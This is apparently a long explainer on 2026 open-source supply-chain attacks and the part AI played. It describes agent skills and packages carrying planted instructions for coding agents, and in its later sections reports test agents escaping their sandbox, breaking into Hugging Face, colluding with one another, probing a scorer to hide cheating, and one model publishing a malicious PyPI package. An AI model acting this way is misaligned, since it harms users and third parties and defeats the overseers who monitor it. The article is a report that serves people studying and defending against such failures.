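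By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. Zenity says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected, because the site counts installs rather than people and some installs came before 11 July. Several of the skills had almost the same count, close to 300,000 each. This would make sense if people usually installed the whole set together and the site counted each skill separately, in which case the number of installations could be nearer 300,000. Many of those may have done no damage, since an agent also had to open the setup guide before anything happened.

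The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Outside researchers and automated checks caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the malicious skills went unnoticed for three weeks. PyPI has had years to build its defences and a community that looks for malware, while skill registries are new. A scanner that looks for harmful code may also miss a harmful instruction in plain English. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be keeping for later attacks.

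Zenity does not say whether the attacker used AI to write any of this. A person could have done it all in a few days. AI mattered because the victims used agents that followed written instructions.

### What changes when an agent installs software by itself

A programmer who asks a chatbot for help still has to install the package it recommends. She may notice that the name looks odd, or look it up and find that somebody created it last week. If the package doesn't exist, she gets an error message and learns that the chatbot was wrong. According to ESET, the user normally takes the final step with a chatbot, but an agent can take it alone.

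A coding agent may choose, install and run a package within seconds, as one of many small steps in a longer task. If the installation fails, the agent tries another name, and the programmer may never find out. If an attacker has registered a name the agent tries, the installation succeeds and the agent continues its task. In ESET's closer study of selected skills, 84% ran commands without waiting for the user to start them.

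The human check was never very strong. Eriksen notes that when npm's command-running tool asks whether to install a missing package, it doesn't show who published the package or when, and he admits he would have agreed without thinking. An agent could in principle be more careful than a tired programmer, since it can look up every package's history each time, but it has to look for the right things. Sonatype says that giving GPT-5 live registry data eliminated every imaginary version. Checking only that a package exists wouldn't help against slopsquatting, because the attacker has already published a package under that name.

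Agents also make the other two methods more dangerous. An agent that reviews pull requests could accept a fake contributor's change before any maintainer has read it, and one that installs packages will immediately try to install a package with an invented name.

### How strong is the evidence?

| | What AI makes easier | What researchers have seen | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake contributors | Keeping up many believable identities for months | An AI agent whose harmless changes passed human review; fake accounts that promoted bad patches | An AI-run identity that got malicious code accepted |
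| Slopsquatting | Predicting which wrong names people will install | Malware under names chosen to match AI inventions; about 1% of invented names registered in six months | How many victims were following an AI's advice |
| Malicious skills | Getting a victim's agent to run the attack | Thousands of malicious skills; one family with 1.7 million counted installs | How many people lost passwords or keys |

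The evidence of real attacks is strongest for malicious skills, though the damage is unknown. Researchers have measured slopsquatting far more carefully, and their results suggest a steady but modest danger. Most invented names don't match any package, and an attack can succeed only if a programmer receives the wrong name after an attacker has registered it and before the registry detects the package.

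The evidence for fake contributors is the weakest, but they could do the most damage. A malicious skill or an invented package reaches only people who install it or whose agents do, while a trusted contributor to a library like XZ Utils could reach nearly every Linux system through an ordinary update. The lack of known cases is also less reassuring than for the other methods, because registries can scan for malicious packages, but a patient contributor does nothing suspicious until the attack. At Jia Tan's pace, an AI-run identity that started work when Robinson made his prediction would not be ready to attack until 2028.

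## How did criminals and states attack open source in 2026, and what part did AI play?

Attackers in 2026 stole passwords and keys from people already trusted to publish open source packages, then published malicious versions of packages that thousands of businesses were using. They rarely spent years earning that trust themselves. Most of these attackers appear to have been criminals, but one group worked for North Korea. The attackers often targeted AI software, and a few tried to make their victims' AI tools help them. There is much less evidence that they used AI to write their code, and the fastest attacks could spread without AI.

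AI can play three parts in an attack on open source. AI tools may be the target, attackers may use a model to write or disguise the malicious code, or an agent may run the attack itself. Journalists tend to mix these up. Most of the investigations come from security companies, which sell more when attacks seem new and frightening, so claims that attackers used AI need evidence outsiders can check.

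### How a supply-chain worm spreads

A supply-chain worm starts with one stolen key, which the attacker uses to publish a tampered version of a package. When another maintainer installs that version, the malicious code searches her computer for keys. If it finds one that can publish packages, it adds itself to every package she controls and releases new versions of them. Some of the people who install those versions are maintainers too, so the cycle repeats. Trent (2026) points out in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that the attacker has nothing more to do after the first release.

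The worm grows as long as each infected maintainer passes it to more than one other maintainer before somebody removes the tampered packages. If each passed it to three others within an hour, one stolen key would lead to 81 newly infected maintainers in the fourth hour, and a single maintainer may control dozens of packages.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, was the model for the attacks of 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the worm infected more than 500 packages, and a new version appeared that November.

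Shai-Hulud did not need AI to spread automatically, because it followed the same fixed instructions on every machine. Unit 42 judged at the time, with moderate confidence, that a language model had written part of the code, because it contained comments and emoji typical of model output. That is fairly weak evidence, since people write such comments too. Even if Unit 42 was right, the model only helped write the worm and did not choose its victims.

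The first successor of 2026 appeared in February. k-reel's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes a worm in at least 19 npm packages, some with names similar to those of real packages. It stole keys for AI services and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants on infected machines. AI tools were both a target and a means of attack. The evidence is good because researchers found the instructions in the code.

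### LiteLLM and the group TeamPCP

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many AI companies in the same way. On 24 March 2026, the day after the OpenSSF's security event in Amsterdam, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. The attack fell in the week of KubeCon, so Robinson may have known about it when he stood by his prediction there.

The attack had begun five days earlier with Trivy, a free program that checks software for known flaws. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP took over one of Trivy's automated accounts on 19 March and used it to release a malicious version. Running Trivy in LiteLLM's build pipeline exposed the key that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

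Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the same campaign to a worm on npm and to KICS, another security scanner. On 27 March the attackers also published malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for phone calls and text messages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that these attacks come in series because the keys attackers steal from one project's users let them tamper with the next project.

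The malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and those of Telnyx for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Users and pipelines downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times, about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. Most of the others were protected because they were pinned to a specific version.

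The attack might have lasted longer if the malware had worked properly. Integrity360 says researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware after 69 minutes because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until their machine crashed. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the discovery with spam and used maintainers' hijacked accounts to close it.

The malware copied passwords and keys, though it isn't clear from how many companies. The thieves found a way to profit from what they stole. Akamai reports that Vect, a ransomware gang, announced a partnership with TeamPCP. Such gangs lock up a company's files and demand money to release them, so a stolen key could be worth far more to Vect than to someone who only wanted to tamper with packages.

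LiteLLM is AI software, so this was an attack on an AI tool, but TeamPCP may not have cared about that. Trivy, KICS and Telnyx are not AI products, and a message that helped researchers identify LiteLLM as the victim mentioned only its 35,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. PyPI does not mention the attackers using AI in its report, but the report starts from the exposed key, so it would not show whether AI had helped anyone break into Trivy.

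### Axios and North Korea

A week later, on 31 March, attackers took over axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to exchange data over the internet. It has more than 100 million downloads a week. In *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, Solar Designer (2026) quotes a description of the attack by axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman.

The attackers had spent about two weeks deceiving Saayman, in an effort he described as "extremely well co-ordinated." They pretended to be the founder of a real company and invited him to an online workspace with the company's branding and what he presumes were fake profiles of its staff. Then they arranged a video meeting, during which he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The update he installed gave the attackers control of the machine.

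The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC, and npm removed both malicious versions at 03:15. Users noticed within the first hour and reported the problem on the project's page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another axios contributor reported the problem again and contacted npm directly.

If downloads were spread evenly, axios would have had about 1.7 million in that time. If the same share of users took the newest version as with LiteLLM, about 700,000 to 850,000 of those downloads were malicious, though the number could be lower because JavaScript projects may pin their packages more often. Confirmed victims include Datadog, which said the attack had affected several components it maintains. Datadog also judged with reasonable confidence that TeamPCP was not involved.

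The evidence points to North Korea instead. In AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, Amazon attributed the attack to a group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet, which steals money, mainly cryptocurrency. Amazon dated its findings to 29 July, according to MeriTalk, and corrected a detail on 11 August.

Amazon also linked the group to three attacks in 2025. In March, the group tampered with typo-crypto, a little-used npm package, apparently as practice. In September, it deceived a maintainer of debug and chalk, two of the most popular packages on npm. Amazon has only medium confidence in these links, which rest on similar code and methods. The link to the axios attack is stronger because Microsoft (2026) names the same group, although it wrongly dates the attack to April.

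Microsoft also blames Sapphire Sleet, with high confidence, for an attack on 17 June on Mastra, a set of tools for building AI agents. The attackers took over a maintainer's account that could publish the whole Mastra family and used it to release malicious versions of more than 140 packages. The only change in the main package was a new dependency with a name similar to that of a popular date library. The attackers had published a harmless version of this dependency the day before as bait.

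The Mastra malware looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On some machines, the attackers then took manual control and installed a more permanent way in. Mastra is a new AI framework, but the group was after money and may have chosen it because the programmers who use it seemed likely to own cryptocurrency.

Of the year's big attacks, the one on axios gives the most reason to suspect that AI helped the attackers directly, though the evidence is thin. Saayman said the attackers had "cloned" the founder's likeness. He compared the deception to the AI-enabled social engineering described in a Google report on UNC1069, a group that Microsoft says overlaps with Sapphire Sleet. But he did not say that a model had generated the faces or voices in the meeting, and the attackers could have staged such a call without AI, using copied photographs and a few accomplices.

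### The Mini Shai-Hulud waves

Attackers ran a campaign they called Mini Shai-Hulud. It was active from 29 April, according to Heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, and first hit packages related to the business software company SAP.

The largest wave began on 11 May with an attack on TanStack, a popular collection of tools for building websites. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They got the project's build pipeline to run their code and stole a temporary key from the pipeline as it ran, so they didn't need a maintainer's password.

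By the next day the worm had reached at least 169 packages and 373 versions on npm and PyPI, according to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* says these included packages tied to the AI company Mistral, the automation company UiPath and the search software OpenSearch.

TanStack learned about the attack from outsiders. The technology site devtake, summarising the project's own account, says the malicious files stayed available for hours because npm doesn't let maintainers delete a version that other packages depend on. By luck, the malware broke the project's tests, which stopped one of the steps that would have published it.

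More waves followed. According to Voss, someone used a maintainer's hijacked account on June 1 to publish malicious versions of 32 packages belonging to Red Hat's cloud services. A week later, attackers used stolen keys to release malicious versions of several PyPI packages, including mem8, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1071* (2026) lists as part of a wave called Hades.

Endor Labs reported six more packages from the Hades wave, all for biological research. The times it gives suggest PyPI blocked each one within 3 to 23 minutes, much faster than it had blocked LiteLLM. By then the security company Socket was listing 473 affected items across the campaign, according to VPN Central's *New Shai-Hulud Wave Hits PyPI Packages Used by MCP and Bioinformatics Developers*.

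Socket suspects that TeamPCP was behind Mini Shai-Hulud, while NewMaxx states this as fact. Later attacks that use the same code could come from anyone who kept a copy. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four npm releases in September contained a known Shai-Hulud program that researchers had not seen for 111 days.

These worms collected cloud passwords, server keys and whatever else they could find, including the settings of AI coding tools, which may contain keys to paid services. AI tools were one target among many, and there is no good reason to think AI played a bigger part in this campaign.

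### ChainDrop

The largest of these attacks came on 4 August, when an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data. A new version of Shai-Hulud, which researchers named ChainDrop, then spread through his other packages and into those of several companies. Published counts of its victims differ widely.

Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages in under four hours. A government advisory, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), gave only a number of versions. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) compared figures from the security companies SafeDep and Aikido.

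| Source of the count | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDep, individually verified | 79 | 353 |
| SafeDep, wider monitoring | 353 | 442 |
| Likhith, evening of 4 August | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido | At least 868 | 1,381 |
| CSA Singapore, 6 August | No figure | Over 1,300 |

The counts can't simply be snapshots of one growing list, because Aikido counted almost twice as many packages as Likhith but far fewer versions. When The Hacker News published its article, nobody could reproduce SafeDep's wider total or Aikido's from a complete public list, so 79 packages is a safe minimum.

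*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the infected packages had two billion installations a month. Three packages account for more than 80% of the total. Keyv has about 127 million downloads a week, or 550 million a month, while flat-cache has 565 million a month and file-entry-cache 557 million. These numbers are close because file-entry-cache depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv, so one installation often counts three times. Without the repeat counts, the total would probably be under a billion.

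Only a small part of those installations could have delivered the worm. The figure covers a whole month, but much of the worm's spread happened within hours. Projects that accept only version 5 of keyv also would not have automatically fetched the malicious release, which was version 6.0.0.

The confirmed damage is much smaller. Muncaster names Deliveroo, Ornikar, OneReach, Picsart and Qlik as companies with infected packages. Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten separate environments. It also found 453 public GitHub repositories that matched how the worm stores stolen data. These belonged to only five accounts, so they don't represent 453 victims.

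Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Unit 42 traced payments to two cryptocurrency exchanges without learning who had made them. The worm shuts down on computers set to Russian. Russian-speaking criminals often build this check into their malware, but anyone could copy it.

ChainDrop stole login details for AI coding tools. It also left files meant to restart it whenever the victim opened the project in the code editor VS Code or in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Unit 42 found that the Claude Code method failed in the sample it studied because it relied on a missing file.

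ChainDrop could also change its behaviour during the attack, which recalls Robinson's fear of something that "adjusts automatically". The operator had configured the worm to look up where to send stolen data, and on 4 August switched every copy to a new address at once. As far as anyone can tell, a person decided to make that switch.

### Attacks from September to November

On 23 September, attackers published malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, which makes MemOS, a memory system for AI agents. One package was an add-on for OpenClaw on npm, and the other was a Python library on PyPI. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm seized npm and PyPI at the same time"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the malicious npm releases alternated with clean ones. The registries had removed all the malicious versions by 28 September.

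The program was a worm, designed to spread through both registries. It ran only when someone used the package, so a check of what happened during installation could miss it. Aikido found no sign that it had spread beyond the two packages it started in. How the attackers got into MemTensor's pipeline remained unconfirmed.

In his 21 October article, Trent cites an attack on Tensorlake, a company that provides infrastructure for AI agents, as an example of the same cycle of stolen keys. He uses the attack to show that such worms have become ordinary, and he does not treat it as larger than ChainDrop.

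On 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, another set of tools for building AI agents. They were on PyPI for about 45 minutes and stole keys for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that with 190,000 downloads a month, "even a 45-minute window adds up". At an even rate, there would have been about 200 downloads in that time, including some of older versions. Compromising a single build pipeline at a large company could still make the attack worthwhile, but it was tiny compared with the one on LiteLLM.

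MemOS, Tensorlake, Agent Framework, LiteLLM and Mastra are all AI products. They make attractive targets because their users tend to have keys to cloud computers and paid models. Some also became popular before their developers had much time to improve security. But Axios, TanStack and keyv have nothing to do with AI, and they gave attackers access to far more users.

### Signs that the attackers used AI

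AWS makes the broadest claim about attackers' use of AI, in the same article that blames North Korea for the axios attack. It says that scanners and reviewers used to catch many malicious packages because of their broken English, thin documentation or code copied from earlier attacks, but that a model can now produce thousands of lines of tidy code, convincing instructions and an invented maintainer.

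All of this is possible, but Amazon doesn't link it to axios, debug, chalk or typo-crypto. It mostly describes what attackers "can" do, and its warning about hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve malware is partly a forecast. Amazon sells Inspector, a service that looks for malicious packages.

AI's ability to make a new package look respectable matters less when attackers hijack an established one like Axios, which already had good documentation, a real maintainer and years of history. When Sapphire Sleet needed a believable new package for the attack on Mastra, it copied a real date library's code and used its author's name. Better fakes would help attackers most with slopsquatting and invented contributors.

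In the clearest examples of AI being used as a tool in these attacks, the AI was the victim's own. In July, the OpenSSF added memtry-cli, an npm package that connects to the user's AI agent, to its database of malicious packages. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-10736* (2026), the package prompted the agent to search the user's folders for chat histories, CVs, applications to the start-up programme Y Combinator and financial documents.

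An ordinary program can easily find a password file because such files have standard names and locations. It is much worse at recognising a promising business plan among thousands of documents, which an AI agent does well. Attackers had tried something similar in August 2025, when they tampered with Nx, a tool for building software, in what AWS describes as an attempt to scale up with generative AI.

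The mistakes in the malware are weak evidence of whether the attackers used AI. The LiteLLM attackers crashed a researcher's computer, the TanStack attackers broke the project's tests, and the ChainDrop attackers forgot a file. A careless person could have made any of these errors, and so could an AI model whose work nobody had checked. An AI company's record of an attacker's conversations, or the attacker's own computer, would be better evidence.

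### Was 2026 worse than 2025?

Well-known attacks on packages were clearly more frequent in 2026.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February | | SANDWORM_MODE |
| March | typo-crypto | Trivy and LiteLLM; axios |
| April and May | | SAP packages; TanStack |
| June | | Red Hat packages; Hades; Mastra |
| August | Nx | ChainDrop |
| September | debug and chalk; Shai-Hulud | Old Shai-Hulud code; MemOS |
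| October | | Tensorlake |
| November | Shai-Hulud again; IndonesianFoods | Microsoft Agent Framework |

The table lists about twice as many attacks for 2026 as for 2025. It isn't a complete count, and articles from 2026 describe that year's attacks in more detail. But the timing also changed. Most of the 2025 attacks came between August and November, while the 2026 attacks continued from February onwards with few breaks.

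It is less clear that individual attacks became larger. ChainDrop infected between 79 and 868 packages, compared with more than 500 for the first Shai-Hulud. AWS cites research by the security company Wiz that found the 2025 attack on debug and chalk affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Unit 42's count of ten environments comes from one company's monitoring, so it is not comparable, but nobody has published an estimate for ChainDrop that approaches Wiz's figure.

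Yearly totals of malicious packages, such as Sonatype's 454,648 for 2025, aren't enough to answer this question. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes one campaign that flooded npm with packages only to collect cryptocurrency rewards. IndonesianFoods, a worm that appeared in November 2025, published another 44,000 packages.

The OpenSSF's database of malicious packages allows a rough estimate for 2026. Its entry for memtry-cli, dated 16 July, is number 10,736. If the database numbers its entries in order from the start of each year, it was adding about 54 a day, or about 20,000 a year. That is less than 5% of Sonatype's total for 2025, even though 2026 had more serious attacks. The two sources count differently, so this doesn't show that malicious packages became rarer.

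### Would the attacks have worked without AI?

Nearly all of these attacks would have been possible without AI. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that ChainDrop's methods were nothing new after Shai-Hulud. If Amazon's attribution is right, the group that deceived axios's maintainer had deceived the maintainer of debug and chalk in much the same way the year before. The TanStack attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes, a speed that a simple script can reach.

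The exceptions are attacks that give instructions to the victim's AI, because they can't work on people who don't use AI. These attacks have caused little confirmed damage so far. SANDWORM_MODE was in only 19 known packages, and ChainDrop did not need Claude Code to spread.

A stronger argument for AI's importance is that the same criminals perhaps could not have carried out so many attacks without it, even if each one could have been done without it. If a model cuts the time needed to write a worm from two weeks to two days, a gang that spends all its time writing code could launch seven times as many attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September, although it was describing cyberattacks in general, not only those on open source.

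But writing code does not seem to have held these attackers back, and a gang waiting for a key gains little from writing its malware faster. ChainDrop's operator registered its web addresses on 22 May and attacked more than ten weeks later. Sapphire Sleet spent two weeks on one maintainer before it could publish anything. TeamPCP moved from Trivy to LiteLLM in five days because it had stolen the right key.

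The increase also has explanations that don't involve AI. Attackers could copy Shai-Hulud's code, each successful theft gave them keys for the next, and more of them knew that the method worked. AI could change these attacks most by reducing the work it takes to deceive maintainers. The axios attack comes closest to an example from 2026, but Saayman thought he had met a group of people.

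## Which attacks on open-source platforms did AI systems carry out themselves?

AI agents carried out most of the work in at least four attacks on open-source projects or platforms that became public in 2026. In one, an unknown person set up an agent called hackerbot-claw to break into projects' build pipelines. The other three began as security tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, during which agents attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack. The agents got furthest at Hugging Face, a site that many open-source AI developers depend on, but they did not use their access to send malicious code to its users.

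### hackerbot-claw

On 20 February 2026, somebody created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" and claimed to run on Claude Opus 4.5, according to the company Pillar Security. Over about 37 hours on 27 and 28 February, it looked for projects with unsafe pipeline settings and sent them pull requests that contained commands. In a badly configured project, the pipeline runs such commands when the pull request arrives, before a maintainer has read it, so the attack didn't depend on maintainers being too tired to notice something wrong.

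According to Boost Security Labs' *MegaGame10418*, the targets included projects belonging to Microsoft and Datadog, the security scanner Trivy, and awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language. Sources differ slightly on how many break-ins succeeded. Cohen (2026) confirmed in *Hackerbot-Claw* that the account's code ran in three projects: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. VPN Central's *Hackerbot-Claw Bot Attacks* says it ran in four of six, and the blogger Stéphane Robert gives a count of at least four of seven, citing the security company StepSecurity. Datadog found malicious contributions in two of its public projects but says its existing defences worked.

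The attacker did the most damage to Trivy, using a stolen key to rename the project, delete its releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and publish a malicious extension on Open VSX, a registry of add-ons for code editors. Like the malicious skills on ClawHub, the extension gave written instructions to the AI assistant on the developer's machine. Robert estimates that users were exposed for about 34 hours, but he found no public trace of the repository that a successful theft would apparently have created. VPN Central reports that Trivy's owner, Aqua, restored the project and released a new version.

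Nobody has publicly identified the person behind the account. Boost Security Labs linked it to a throwaway account, MegaGame10418, which the attacker may have used to practise for the campaign, although some of its activity looked like an ordinary security training exercise. Boost also says the attacker used OpenClaw.

It is also unclear how much the agent did alone. The claim that it was autonomous and the name of the model both come from the account's own description. An operator who wanted attention would have had reason to exaggerate. Cohen calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous", so a person may have chosen the targets or stepped in when something failed.

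Robinson knew about this attack when he stood by his prediction at KubeCon. He had signed the OpenSSF's warning about it, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026), dated 1 March. The warning calls hackerbot-claw an "autonomous attack campaign" and says it had compromised several high-profile projects. If Techzine is right that Robinson still expected the big breach three weeks later, he did not think this attack was enough to fulfil his prediction.

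On 19 March, TeamPCP also stole from Trivy, beginning the series of thefts that led to LiteLLM. If TeamPCP used a key stolen in February, hackerbot-claw helped cause one of the year's most serious supply-chain attacks. Cohen published his report on 3 March, too early to settle whether it did.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, where people publish and download AI models and datasets much as programmers share packages on npm or PyPI. Anyone who controlled the site could send altered files to many developers.

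The agents were taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The models left their test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give most of the dates.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
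| 8 | Agents taking the test reached the internet |
| 10 | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' keys that were already public |
| 11 | Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face's record of the agents' actions ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown AI system |
| 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 | OpenAI connected them with the break-in and told Hugging Face |
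| 21 | OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents took these actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, averaging about 163 an hour. The count starts two days before the first commands on Hugging Face's servers because it includes preparations elsewhere. It is a minimum because it covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

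In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging system. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names suggest they relate to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym.

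Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and apps on the company's site. Hugging Face also checked its own published packages and the software images it distributes, and found them clean. The later timeline gives the same conclusion.

The agents did write to the site, using public datasets to store stolen files and pass commands to one another. On 13 July, they also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft pull request there, which set off an automated build. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release. But the agents had reached the system that builds and tests Hugging Face's code, where a supply-chain attack on its users might have started.

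### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later read about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and gave a more complicated explanation. They told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce the secret answer to any task by cheating. They said the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could hide the cheating from it.

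According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores, so it did not work even as cheating. Some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, which says that the scorer also checks whether a model used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's internal version did not check this.

The agents worked together although the test was meant to keep them apart. METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. They joined gradually, as one found a way in and others copied it. The agents mostly discussed the hardest tasks, with 93% of the tasks they discussed coming from the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

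One agent wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then went ahead when a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, although no person had approved anything.

### Which models were responsible?

In July, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach and blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August, OpenAI was describing the second model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, despite having called it "pre-release". OpenAI said the prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

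The prototype did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the break-ins and copied some private data into a public dataset. Customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards that OpenAI had left out of the test. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. In some cases, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

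### How OpenAI missed the warnings

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. By 16 July it had fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen keys and made the attack public. But the break-in had continued over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that it had been too slow to act on the first signs.

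OpenAI had seen warnings much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents passing messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool led staff to an ExploitGym run that was probing OpenAI's network, but the employees on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the unknown attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, it learned that its own agents were the attacker.

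Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone analysing an attack from someone carrying one out. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. Hackers on Russian-language forums had discussed misusing the same model a month earlier, in June.

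### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package on PyPI

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and within a day it had found three incidents involving real organisations. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. A later search uncovered a fourth incident, from January. At least one smaller case had therefore happened six months before the attack on Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) had called "the first significant autonomous AI hack".

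Only one of the four incidents involved an open-source registry. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 was taking a test from the security testing company Irregular, in which it had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access.

Mythos 5 found a document in which the invented company told its employees to install a Python package that did not exist. The model then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI so that the company's computers would install it. This is similar to slopsquatting, except that the unused name came from a document, not from a model's mistake. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions to get the package online, most of them attempts to open a PyPI account.

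Fifteen real systems then installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that automatically download new packages and check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its login details in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. No other victims have been found, and an ordinary programmer had no reason to install a new package with an unfamiliar name.

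The best estimate is that the package stayed online for about one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. A figure of about 90 minutes has also circulated, but Anthropic, which has the full record of the run, wrote "roughly one hour" in July and, after a much longer investigation, "within an hour" in September. The malicious versions of LiteLLM stayed online longer, but they reached far more users mainly because people already relied on LiteLLM.

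### From an operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The argument seemed reasonable. Claude had been told to attack and that it had no internet access. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing what it found as part of a simulation. In another of the incidents, a newer research model had stopped after identifying its target as real, which suggested that the problem was already shrinking.

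Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still blamed the setup but also faulted the models for reasoning that favoured the conclusion they needed and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

The main evidence came from a test in which Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that a system was real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to tell real systems from simulated ones, but it stopped doing so once it was committed to a plan.

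Anthropic then replayed the episode from just before Mythos 5 settled on uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole explanation. The model abandoned the upload every time only when Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

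The case for steady improvement also weakened. When Anthropic replayed the run in which the research model had stopped attacking, the model kept attacking in most replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

To compare models, Anthropic built a similar test whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The newer models acted only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so the results can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

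Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run has finished, and they would have missed the PyPI incident. Because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, the monitors also treated it as simulated.

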